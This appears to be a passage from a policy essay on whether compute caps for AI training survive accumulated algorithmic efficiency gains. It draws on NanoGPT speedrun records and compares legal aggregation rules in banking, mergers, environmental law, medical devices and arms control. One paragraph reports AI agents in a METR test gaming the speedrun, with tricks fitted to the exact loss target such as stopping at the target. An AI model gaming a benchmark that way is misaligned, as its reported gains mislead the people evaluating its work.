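| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention on a GPU) | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Product of these three gains | 3.65x | 1.92x |
| Measured gain with all three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

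The combined gains are only 5% to 6% below the products of the separate gains. The shortfall may be this small because Sanderson and colleagues added techniques to an old recipe, while the MIT researchers removed them from a modern one, where a missing part can do more damage. The three techniques may also interact less. Either way, the shortfall matters to any rule that sums separately measured gains. It disappears if each gain is measured on top of the latest recipe, because the gains then multiply exactly to the total.

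The size of the model tested also matters, since layer normalisation and rotary encoding would each exceed a 1.5x threshold on the smaller model but fall below it on the larger one.

### Large gains, small gains and who can find them

Sanderson and colleagues call sparse attention and multi-query attention compute-dependent, because they hurt a small model but become useful at scale. Both reduce the work or memory a model needs to relate words to one another. The team's experiments showed only that the harm nearly vanished in the larger model. The evidence for large benefits comes from their reading of older papers, from which they estimate gains of 20x to 50x for the transformer, 7x to 11x for mixture-of-experts designs and 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention. They estimate gains of about 1.7x each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which help at every scale.

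Henry Josephson, a member of the team, argues in an Epoch AI essay that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. This also favours year B, although some of the estimates are rough. The 11x estimate for mixture-of-experts designs comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model, which differ in many other ways. The MIT researchers reviewed several controlled comparisons and estimated a gain of at most 2x.

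Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an account closer to year A. Epoch AI quotes him as writing that every frontier company regularly finds many efficiency gains, "frequently small ones (~1.2x), sometimes medium-sized ones (~2x)" and occasionally one of about 10x. He is in a position to know what one such company finds, but he doesn't give the number of gains, and yearly progress depends heavily on that number. A company that found a 1.2x gain every two months would improve 3x a year from those alone, and one that found a gain every month would improve 8.9x. These figures assume that the gains don't overlap, and Amodei does not say whether anyone measured them together.

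Companies also keep many of these results secret, so several may have found the same gain separately. Adding up each company's gains would then overstate drift across the field.

People with only a few chips could probably find some of these gains. Judging by the experiments in the original papers, about half of the innovations catalogued in Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* needed no more than 8 H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips of an older type. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the 16 H100s that their agreement leaves unmonitored could repeat all of them in 42 minutes.

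Since the transformer was also very valuable, a compute cap wouldn't leave only small gains within reach of small groups.

The catalogue's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap would obstruct many more innovations. But Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and turn to ideas that need less of it.

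### A public record of small gains

The experiments above test techniques that people already considered important. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, chose ones that had appeared repeatedly across families of models. Selecting techniques this way tends to miss 1.05x gains, which rarely become well known. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a better place to look for them.

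*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) challenges contestants to train a model on eight H100 chips, as fast as possible, until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change almost anything except the chips and the text. Every record comes with its code, and the next contestant usually starts from that code. The starting point, a 124-million-parameter copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, took 45 minutes to train.

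METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 82 records by April 2026 that together made training 33x faster. The newest time found for this section is 77.34 seconds, which Wang (2026) announced on social media in June. That would make the total speedup 35x, but the comparison is inexact because a change in the timing rules in early 2025 added about four seconds.

Dividing each record time by the next gives the gain per record. Jordan's log covers the first 20 improvements, which took the time from 45 minutes to 2.93, or 15.3x. Nine of them were gains of at least 1.1x:

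| Record | Main change | New time (minutes) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26x |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12x |
| 5 | Four changes to the model's design and starting values | 15.2 | 1.47x |
| 6 | Muon's extra work spread across the chips | 13.1 | 1.16x |
| 8 | Separate tables for input and output words | 10.8 | 1.11x |
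| 9 | Extra connections between layers, other adjustments | 8.2 | 1.32x |
| 12 | A new attention library, which allowed longer texts | 5.03 | 1.43x |
| 15 | Extra word tables, code optimisation | 3.95 | 1.12x |

The other eleven ranged from 1.02x to 1.09x. According to METR, none of the 63 records after record 19 cut the time by more than 8% (about 1.09x). Together, though, they cut it by 57% (2.3x). The next table applies three thresholds to the whole log, assuming the restricted records were removed and the rest stayed the same.

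| Threshold | Records restricted, of 81 | Share of records permitted | Combined gain permitted | Permitted gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0 | 100% | 33x | 6.2x |
| 1.2x | 5 | 94% | 6.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.1x | 9 | 89% | 4.1x | 2.1x |

A 1.5x threshold would have restricted nothing in almost two years of the contest. The permitted gain per year happens to be the same as in year A. Even a 1.1x threshold would have let the method double in efficiency every year. It would probably have allowed more, since several of the restricted records combined separate changes that contestants could have submitted one at a time.

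Later gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from many small changes, as one three-month stretch of 2025 shows. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved, from half a second to four seconds. The savings add up to 28 seconds. For that to be a 20% drop, the starting time must have been about 140 seconds, so the largest change cut it by about 3%.

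An important new idea can also produce a small gain. Muon cut the training time by a factor of 1.26, although Jordan estimates that it learns about 1.5x as much from each piece of text. Developers have since used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In an April 2026 analysis, METR (2026) sorted the records by how original the idea was and classed Muon as a breakthrough. Contributions it rated shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a software library, provided about 21x of the 31x speedup up to then.

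### How far the speedrun represents frontier training

The speedrun probably overstates the drift that a government would face. It measures training time on fixed chips, so it counts software speedups that a FLOP-based measure would ignore. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) labels the early records by type, and those labelled parallelization, framework or data type contributed about 1.3x of the total 5.8x speedup up to record 10. By record 21, the model needed only 0.73 billion tokens of text, down from 10 billion. Most of the early speedup therefore came from more efficient learning.

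Much of that early progress also came from catching up with published research. METR attributes 6.7x of the speedup to techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0x to ideas they adapted and 1.6x to ideas they invented. The 2019 recipe lacked years of published improvements, and adding those is easier than improving a recipe that already has them. After record 19, when most contributions were original, the pace was about 2x a year, and each gain was below 1.1x.

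The model is also tiny, and Jordan accepts that some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. He tested this by applying the October 2024 version of the recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as large. The larger model matched GPT-2's score on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for the earlier reproduction, a gain of 2.5x. The same version had made training the small model between 3.4x and 3.8x faster. On a log scale, around 70% of the gain remained at the larger size, though one test at 1.5 billion parameters is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

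Still, the speedrun shows that drift can take little work. METR estimates that contributors spent about 1,650 hours on all 82 records, less than one person's working year. This excludes the work behind the ideas they took from published research. Based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. The effort required stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR calls these figures very uncertain and doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range.

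Contributors mostly experimented on a single H100 and used eight for the final tests. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Contributors could do all of this work on the 16 chips that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

Ten of the contest's 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup. A few people who publish their code can produce much of the drift on this scale, without a whole research field or any agreement to divide the work.

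Short training runs made the small gains measurable. A contestant must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. This takes little compute when a run lasts under two minutes. An agency could hardly repeat a run that takes weeks, so it might be unable to tell how much drift had occurred in larger models.

### Post-training and AI agents

There is much less evidence on post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining. The 10x estimate for reasoning models describes one large shift, which a threshold would restrict if the regulator could separate the shift from the compute that went into it. No published study seems to divide the smaller post-training improvements by size, and Barnett's catalogue excludes them. Barnett noted in 2025 that post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining, though developers' spending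 on it was growing. METR expects that researchers can check some post-training gains with little compute, which would help small groups accumulate them. Drift may therefore be faster in post-training, but nobody has shown this.

AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision, have begun to contribute small improvements to the speedrun. METR's April analysis found four records that credited an AI system alongside a human. *Aster* (2026), a paper about one of these systems, reports speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of those records. The June record that Wang announced cut the time by 3%. He described it as "AI-for-AI work" by a group called Recursive SI. Any threshold that a regulator could enforce would permit all of these improvements.

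METR also ran its own test in 2026, starting AI agents from record 78 of the speedrun. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR repeated the runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged that around half of that speedup came from changes worth keeping. Much of the rest relied on tricks fitted to the exact loss target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached it.

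A 3x improvement would take 74 successive gains of 1.5%, and METR found that each further gain cost the agents more than the last. Because of these rising costs, agents did worse than human contributors when the budget was large. METR attributes part of the cost to its own setup, in which the agents ran many wasteful experiments. It did not test people working with agents.

The AI company Prime Intellect let agents run about 10,000 experiments on another version of the speedrun. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. However, combining methods is what turns many lawful results into one large gain.

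## Rules that count related results together

An aggregation rule treats several related results as one and compares their combined gain with the threshold. It is meant to prevent splitting, and sometimes drift. If a laboratory publishes six related results of 1.47x each, the agency multiplies them and compares the product, about 10x, with the 1.5x threshold.

The hard part is deciding which results are related. An agency has to find them among thousands of publications a year, and researchers need to know before they publish whose results will count alongside their own.

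### Five tests and three cases

Legislators could link results by author or organisation, funder, date, technical purpose, or proof that someone meant to evade the rule. The table applies each test to three hypothetical cases. In each case, six results of 1.47x are published in the same year under a 1.5x threshold. In the first case, they all come from one laboratory. In the second, they come from six laboratories with one result each, and in the third, from six academics who have never met.

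| Test | One laboratory | Six laboratories | Six unconnected academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same author or organisation | Links all six | Links none, unless they have a common owner | Links none |
| Same funding | Links all six | Links those with a common backer | Links those with the same public funder, and everyone else it pays |
| Same period | Links all six | Links all six | Links all six, and every other result that year |
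| Same technical purpose | Depends on how broadly the law defines the purpose | Same | Same |
| Intent to evade | Links all six if records prove a plan | Links them only if they agreed to divide the work | No intent to prove |

The organisation test is the easiest to apply. It would stop the single laboratory at its second result, when the combined gain reaches 2.2x, and the laboratory could predict this because it knows what it has published. But the test is harder on large organisations. A company whose staff publish thirty unrelated gains of 1.05x in a year has a combined gain of 4.3x, while each of thirty small companies with one such gain has only 1.05x. Large companies would therefore have a reason to move research teams into separate firms.

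A funding test would cover some of those firms, since a parent company that pays for six laboratories links them. It works badly for universities, because one national science agency may fund thousands of researchers who know nothing of each other's work. If the law counted public grants, the six academics' results would be added to those of all these researchers, and if it ignored public grants, it would probably miss the academics altogether.

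A shared time period is too weak a reason on its own to count results together, because it would group every result in the field from that period. It is mainly useful for limiting how far back another test for related results applies.

How much the purpose test covers depends on its wording. A purpose of "reducing training compute" covers nearly every result that an effect-based limit is meant to restrict. Under a narrower purpose, such as "better optimizers", one laboratory could release an optimizer, a load-balancing method and a new number format without any two of them counting together. DeepSeek-V3 combined techniques as different as these.

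Any test that covers the six academics makes one person answerable for what strangers did. The first academic's 1.47x result is lawful. The second academic's result brings the total to 2.2x and breaks the rule, even if it was published only a day later by someone who hadn't seen the first paper. An agency could avoid this by making everyone submit results in advance and telling each researcher how much room was left, but it would then be keeping a running total for the whole field, which is a cumulative budget.

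### Cash payments and proof of purpose

US law on cash payments uses the intent test. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to "structure" a transaction to evade the report. The standard example is a customer who breaks one large payment into several small ones.

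The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Nevada in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank. A jury found that he knew about the banks' duty to report and had split the money to avoid it.

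The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause at the time applied to anyone "willfully violating" the law, so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring itself was illegal. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people may split up cash transactions for reasons that aren't wicked. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and others might fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

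Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that someone who breaks up tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report is hardly innocent. He thought the new requirement would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Nearly all the federal appeals courts had taken his side. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, the first to disagree did so only in 1993.

Eight months later, in September 1994, Congress sided with the dissent and gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which allows up to five years in prison and omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors no longer have to show that the defendant knew structuring was a crime, but they still have to prove that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

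An offence modelled on this law would suit the case of the single laboratory, and it could also cover results published under different names. Section 5324 applies to anyone who assists. Ratzlaf's wife and the casino employee were his co-defendants, and he later gave three other people cash to buy more cheques. Six laboratories that agreed to divide a gain would be in a similar position to Ratzlaf and the people who helped him.

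Purpose would be harder to prove in research, though. Few people have an ordinary reason to buy a series of $9,500 cheques from different banks. Ratzlaf and his wife also tried to buy two cheques at once at some banks and cancelled when staff said the bank would have to file a report. A laboratory's papers would prove little, as the DeepSeek case showed. Investigators would need evidence closer to the cancelled purchases, such as a message in which a team leader withholds a result because it would exceed the threshold.

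Ratzlaf could lawfully have paid the whole $100,000 in cash, and the government lost only a report. A research limit, by contrast, would already forbid the whole 10x gain, so a structuring offence would add most where a team planned the division of the gain before it tested the parts together.

US law also counts some transactions together without requiring proof of intent. The next section of the code requires banks to identify and record anyone who buys cheques with $3,000 or more in cash, and it treats purchases made at about the same time as a single purchase. Treasury regulations require a bank to add up a customer's cash transactions on the same business day if it knows about them. Both rules cover only what one person does in a short time, and the only immediate consequence is paperwork.

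None of these rules would apply to the six academics, who would have no plan for a prosecutor to find.

### Mergers and the two-year window

The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 links transactions by party and date, regardless of motive. Companies must notify the European Commission before completing a merger if their turnover is large enough. Under the main test, their combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. When a company sells only part of its business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. Without the link between transactions, a seller could therefore avoid the notification requirement by selling a business in parts.

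Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats two or more sales of parts of a business between the same parties within two years as a single merger dated to the last sale. Suppose a large company buys three divisions from the same seller at six-month intervals, each with an EU turnover of €100 million. The third purchase brings the total to €300 million, and the companies must notify the Commission of all three together. The Commission has to establish only who the parties were, when the sales happened and how much turnover each involved. A company can't avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary, because the regulation counts the turnover of the whole corporate group.

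The two years are counted back from the latest sale, so splitting sales across the end of a calendar year does not avoid the limit. *Ratzlaf* mentions taxpayers who got around an annual limit this way, giving away $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day so that each gift fell within a separate year's allowance.

A similar rule for research would count together everything a laboratory and its affiliates had published in the past two years. It would cover the single laboratory in the example without anyone having to investigate its motives. It would also cover an honest laboratory that happened to have two productive years, just as the merger rule covers sellers who weren't trying to avoid notification.

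But sales to different buyers fall outside Article 5(2), and so would results from separate laboratories. If ten unrelated laboratories each stayed just within 1.5x over every two-year period, and their gains combined without overlap, the field would improve 57.7x in two years, or 7.6x a year. That is more than twice the 3x a year in the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress.

Timing matters more for research than for mergers. The Commission can wait for the sale that crosses the threshold because it can still block that sale or order companies to undo a completed merger. An agency can't undo publication, so by the time a sixth paper crossed a threshold, readers would already have the other five. Either the limit on research would have to be low enough that the earlier results were harmless together, or laboratories would have to submit results before publishing them.

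### Forests, bogs and unrelated developers

European environmental law goes further and covers the combined effects of projects by unrelated people. EU countries must assess the likely environmental effects of certain projects before allowing them. For some types, they may set size thresholds to decide which projects need an assessment.

Ireland set such thresholds for forestry, land reclamation, and the intensive farming of uncultivated land. From 1996, it required an assessment for new forest only above 70 hectares, down from 200. To prevent splitting, it counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years towards the threshold, so the test combined organisation, place and period.

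The European Commission took Ireland to court, arguing among other things that this was not enough. Different developers could plant a whole conservation area without any assessment if each stayed within 70 hectares. The Commission pointed to Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares, where some planting had gone ahead with no single project exceeding the threshold. Thirty developers planting 70 hectares each could have covered all of it.

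The EU Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). It held that a country exceeds its discretion if it sets a threshold for assessing projects by size alone and does not also prevent people from getting round the law by splitting projects. A country also exceeds its discretion if it ignores the cumulative effect of projects, because all projects of a certain type may then escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects. The Commission did not have to prove that the Irish rules had caused any damage, only that they could let such projects escape assessment.

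This reasoning covers drift as well as splitting and is the closest legal parallel to the situation of the six academics. But the ruling binds governments, and does not settle which developer must pay when several projects together make an assessment necessary. A government can meet the obligation by considering the location and surroundings of each new project. The agency can visit a bog and see how much of it is already forest, but it would have to use experiments to estimate how much efficiency had accumulated in AI training.

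The consequences also help to explain why environmental rules can count strangers' projects together. A developer who needs an assessment has to study the project's effects and may still get permission. Merger rules, which make the parties wait and may block the deal, require a narrower link. Under US law, people who split up cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements can go to prison, but prosecutors must prove that purpose. A ban on publication backed by criminal penalties would be closer to the cash rule. Legislators who wanted to link results as loosely as environmental rules link projects would probably find a duty to report easier to justify than a ban.

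### The EU's one-third rule for modified models

The EU also has a threshold for changes to AI models. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider too only if the change is significant. The Commission uses compute as an indicator, so a modification is likely to count as significant if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP.

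The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below it, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify what happens when one company makes several changes over time that together pass the one-third threshold. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole life and counts training compute cumulatively elsewhere in the guidelines. The Commission does count the original developer's work together, treating everything the developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model.

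Suppose a model gets four updates, each using 10% of the original compute. If its developer makes them, the Commission counts the compute for all four. If another company makes them, it is uncertain whether their combined 40% means the company has exceeded the threshold.

The criterion refers to "the original model", but the Commission does not seem to have settled which model that is when a second company modifies what a first has already modified. If each company compares the compute it adds with the training compute of the model it received, five in a row could each add just under a third without exceeding the threshold, and the last model would have about 4.2 times the training compute of the first ((4/3)^5). If each company instead counted all the compute added since the first model and compared that with the first model's training compute, the second company would exceed the threshold.

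An earlier draft of the guidelines had a stricter rule. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, the draft added the compute used for the modification to the compute used for the original training, even though different companies had paid for them. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the modifier could face the heavier duties for such models. This applied only to companies that knew the total or could reasonably be expected to know it. The published guidelines do not seem to include the rule. The 2025 text may also no longer be the Commission's latest guidance, since Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new guidance on general-purpose AI among that summer's developments.

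Even if the Commission added up successive changes, the total would measure compute, not efficiency. A company that learned to fine-tune with a tenth of the compute would fall further below the threshold. The Commission also lets developers leave out compute spent on exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, so the AI Act does not address the efficiency gains that matter for a compute cap.

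### Comparing with a fixed reference

An agency can also account for accumulated gains without deciding which results belong together. If it compares every new result with the same baseline, earlier gains still count when somebody adds a new one.

US regulation of medical devices works the opposite way. Since 1976, companies have been able to sell most medium-risk devices without clinical trials if they show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device. Over a chain of such comparisons, small differences can add up until the newest device is very different from the first, which critics call predicate creep.

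The best-known example is the ASR XL, an all-metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's predicates back through dozens of devices over more than five decades. The case shows that reviewers can approve every step without anyone comparing the last device with the first. It doesn't prove that the chain caused the failure, since a bad design might also pass a comparison with a single predicate.

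A fixed predicate wouldn't necessarily be better for patients. In 2018, FDA officials proposed to push companies towards newer predicates, because they wanted new devices to match the safety of recent ones and the standard to move as technology improved. A government trying to preserve a compute cap wants the standard to stay fixed, so arms control is a closer model.

The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile. Both countries wanted to keep improving their existing missiles, so the negotiators had to define when an improved missile became a new type. A missile counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry towards a target) differed by more than 5% from that of the missiles either side had flight-tested by 1 May 1979.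 It also counted as new if it had a different number of stages from those earlier missiles or switched between liquid and solid fuel.

The reference date matters more than the percentage. If engineers could have compared each version with the one before it, fifteen 5% increases would have doubled a missile's throw-weight. Because the reference was fixed in 1979, all changes together had to stay within 5%, however many there were and whoever made them.

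The negotiators also set a combined limit for missile silos. The 1972 agreement between the two countries limited increases in silo dimensions to 10–15%, but left unclear whether a country could enlarge both the depth and the diameter. Increasing both by 15% would increase the volume by 52%. SALT II limited the total increase in volume to 32% of the original and let each country choose which dimension to change. An agency would make the same kind of change if it limited the combined gain in training efficiency instead of judging each gain separately.

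SALT II also shows how a fixed reference can fail. The US never ratified the treaty, although both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 5% rule with its SS-25 missile, which Soviet officials described as a permitted update of the older SS-13. Part of the dispute was about the throw-weight of the SS-13. A threshold of a few per cent helps little if the parties disagree by more than that about the reference, and the efficiency of a training method is much harder to define than the weight of a missile.

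### How a fixed reference becomes a budget

In AI research, an agency that fixes the reference recipe can still miss accumulated gains if it adds each new technique to that recipe by itself. If a 10x gain were split into six equal pieces, each would measure 1.47x, and the agency would permit them all. To capture the total, the agency has to add each new technique to the best available recipe and compare the result with the reference. The table shows the three ways of measuring the six pieces, assuming that their gains multiply exactly.

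| Piece published | Latest recipe with the piece, against the latest recipe without it | Piece alone on the reference recipe | Latest recipe with the piece, against the reference recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47x | 1.47x | 1.47x |
| 2 | 1.47x | 1.47x | 2.15x |
| 3 | 1.47x | 1.47x | 3.16x |
| 4 | 1.47x | 1.47x | 4.64x |
| 5 | 1.47x | 1.47x | 6.81x |
| 6 | 1.47x | 1.47x | 10x |

Only the last column exceeds 1.5x, starting at the second piece. The agency gets this figure without knowing who published the pieces or why, so the method works as well for the six academics as for the single laboratory. The method also counts any interactions between techniques.

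Counting related results together also turns a per-result threshold into a limit on their total. After the first piece, only 2% of improvement remains before the total reaches 1.5x, so the next researcher breaks the rule with a gain of just 1.03x. Once the total reaches the limit, the agency has to forbid every further gain it can detect.

The limit therefore caps the field's total progress since the reference date at a log gain of 0.41. This is very strict, though the same threshold looked generous for a single result. If efficiency improves 3x a year, researchers would reach the cap in about four and a half months. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, they would reach it in two months, and at Gundlach's 1.6x, in about ten.

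An agency could relieve the pressure by updating the reference, but that would let small gains compound again. If it adopted the latest lawful recipe as the reference each January, the field could improve by 1.5x every year, or 7.6x over five years. The rule would then limit the rate of progress. That might be a reasonable compromise, since 1.5x a year is much slower than most estimates of current progress, but a compute cap would still weaken.

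Measuring the total gain directly also takes more compute as gains accumulate, because the agency has to train the reference recipe until it matches the new one. If the new recipe is 10x as efficient and its test run takes 10^21 FLOP, the matching run with the reference recipe takes 10^22. At 100x, it takes 10^23, a tenth of the largest training run that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. A strict limit keeps the matching run small as long as people obey it, but the run would be large if the agency had to measure gains that had built up in secret or in countries outside the agreement.

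The method that takes less compute is to measure each gain on top of the latest recipe and multiply the results. The reference recipe stays fixed, but the agency doesn't have to rerun it. Random errors partly cancel over many measurements, but consistent ones don't. If the agency underestimated every gain by 1%, it would miss a factor of 1.35 after thirty results, which is about three quarters of a 1.5x limit on a log scale. An occasional direct comparison with the reference recipe would reveal the error.

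Even if gains are measured against a fixed reference, the last researcher is answerable for earlier gains. Under the merger rule, the last transaction also triggers the obligation, but the same companies made the earlier transactions. In AI research, the last researcher may not know the people who made the earlier gains.

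## How a cumulative effective-compute budget works

A cumulative budget limits the total gain from the start, so nobody has to decide which results are related. An agency chooses a reference recipe and date, then keeps estimating A(t), the factor by which the best permitted methods at time t are more efficient than that recipe. A(t) is 1 on the reference date and 3 once developers can reach the same performance with a third of the compute. A run's effective compute is A(t) multiplied by its training compute, and legislators set E, the maximum effective compute allowed for any run.

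They could enforce E by capping A(t) itself, which means forbidding further efficiency research once the total gain reaches a set maximum. Or they could leave research alone and lower the compute cap as methods improve:

C(t) = E / A(t)

C(t) is the largest lawful training run at time t. Since ln C(t) = ln E − ln A(t), the agency subtracts the log of each efficiency gain from the log of the cap. A 2x gain halves the cap, whether it comes from one discovery or from 35 improvements of 2% each. A laboratory that split a 10x gain into six pieces would still lower the cap to a tenth of its old level, as if it had published the gain whole.

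### A worked example

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold). The table shows how the cap would fall if E were 10^24 FLOP and the agreement started on the reference date. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster in the draft, would take to complete a run at the cap, using the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

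| Total efficiency A | Compute cap, E / A | Years to reach it at 3x a year | Years to reach it at 6x a year | Time for 16 H100s to train at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 203 days |
| 10 | 10^23 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 73 days |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 24 days |
| 100 | 10^22 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 7 days |

When A reaches 100, the cap falls to the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The middle category of approved and monitored runs is then empty, because every run large enough to need approval is also unlawful. Any further gain would push the cap below the threshold, where nobody monitors runs. The agency could lower the threshold in step with the cap, but by the time A reached 100, it would have to monitor runs of 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can finish in about 28 hours.

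As the last column shows, a falling cap does not constrain hidden clusters, whose owners benefit from every published gain. Capping A(t) addresses this, but it restricts research.

Legislators could also combine the two. With a compute cap of 10^23 FLOP from the first day and a ban on gains that would take A above 10, effective compute could never exceed 10^24 if everyone complied. The compute cap would not need revising, and the agency would only have to know whether A was still below 10. The drawback for developers is that, in the early years, a run at the cap would have as little as a tenth of the effective compute that E allows.

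### Which methods count as the starting point

The result also depends on the reference date. Scher and colleagues based their thresholds on the models of 2025, and they warn that models trained at the Strict Threshold will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the cap. If methods improve 3x a year, a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP after about a year and a half, or after about eleven months at 6x a year.

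A budget that starts counting on the day an agreement begins leaves out the progress made while governments were negotiating. Governments could include it by setting an earlier reference date. If the agreement took effect two years after that date, and methods had improved 3x a year in the meantime, A would already be 9 and the cap would start at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The reference recipe has to be one that someone has described in detail, as DeepSeek did for V3, so that inspectors from several countries can run it. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so some would probably already be more efficient than the recipe on the reference date. A company whose secret methods are 3x as efficient as the recipe could train at a cap of 10^24 FLOP and get an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

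### Reviews instead of a formula

The draft agreements so far leave the adjustment to later decisions. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and have countries regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21. Article III states that both numbers are "imperfect proxies" and that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. The member countries would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and a future international agency would adjust both thresholds.

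Miotti defines an algorithmic improvement broadly, as any advance that cuts the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or makes it more capable. But the treaty bans systems rather than research, so it would slow such improvements only indirectly. It also doesn't specify how far the thresholds should fall, so the agency would have to estimate something like A(t) and persuade governments to accept the result.

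Effective compute can also exceed the limit between yearly reviews. If methods improve 3x a year and the cap doesn't change, effective compute will be three times the limit by the next review, or six times if they improve 6x. The agency could instead set each year's cap using the A it expects at the end of the year, but developers would then start each year with less compute than E allows.

More frequent reviews would also reduce the overshoot. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggested that the US government re-examine the reporting threshold in its 2023 executive order on AI (revoked by President Trump in January 2025) at least every couple of months. With an adjustment every two months, the overshoot would be about 1.2x for gains of 3x a year and 1.35x for gains of 6x a year.

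### The case for and against lowering a threshold

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine whether compute thresholds should fall as methods improve. They discuss thresholds like the EU's 10^25 FLOP, which identify models for closer scrutiny but don't ban them. The argument for lowering such a threshold is that it would keep corresponding to the same level of capability.

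Heim and Koessler also give an argument for raising the threshold. As methods improve, more people can train capable models, so a falling threshold brings in start-ups and academics who can less easily afford to comply, and regulators have to supervise them all. They call this a possible regulatory dilemma. The dilemma is sharper under a ban. A university group with a few dozen chips might be in no danger of exceeding the cap in its first year, but by the fourth an ordinary experiment could be illegal.

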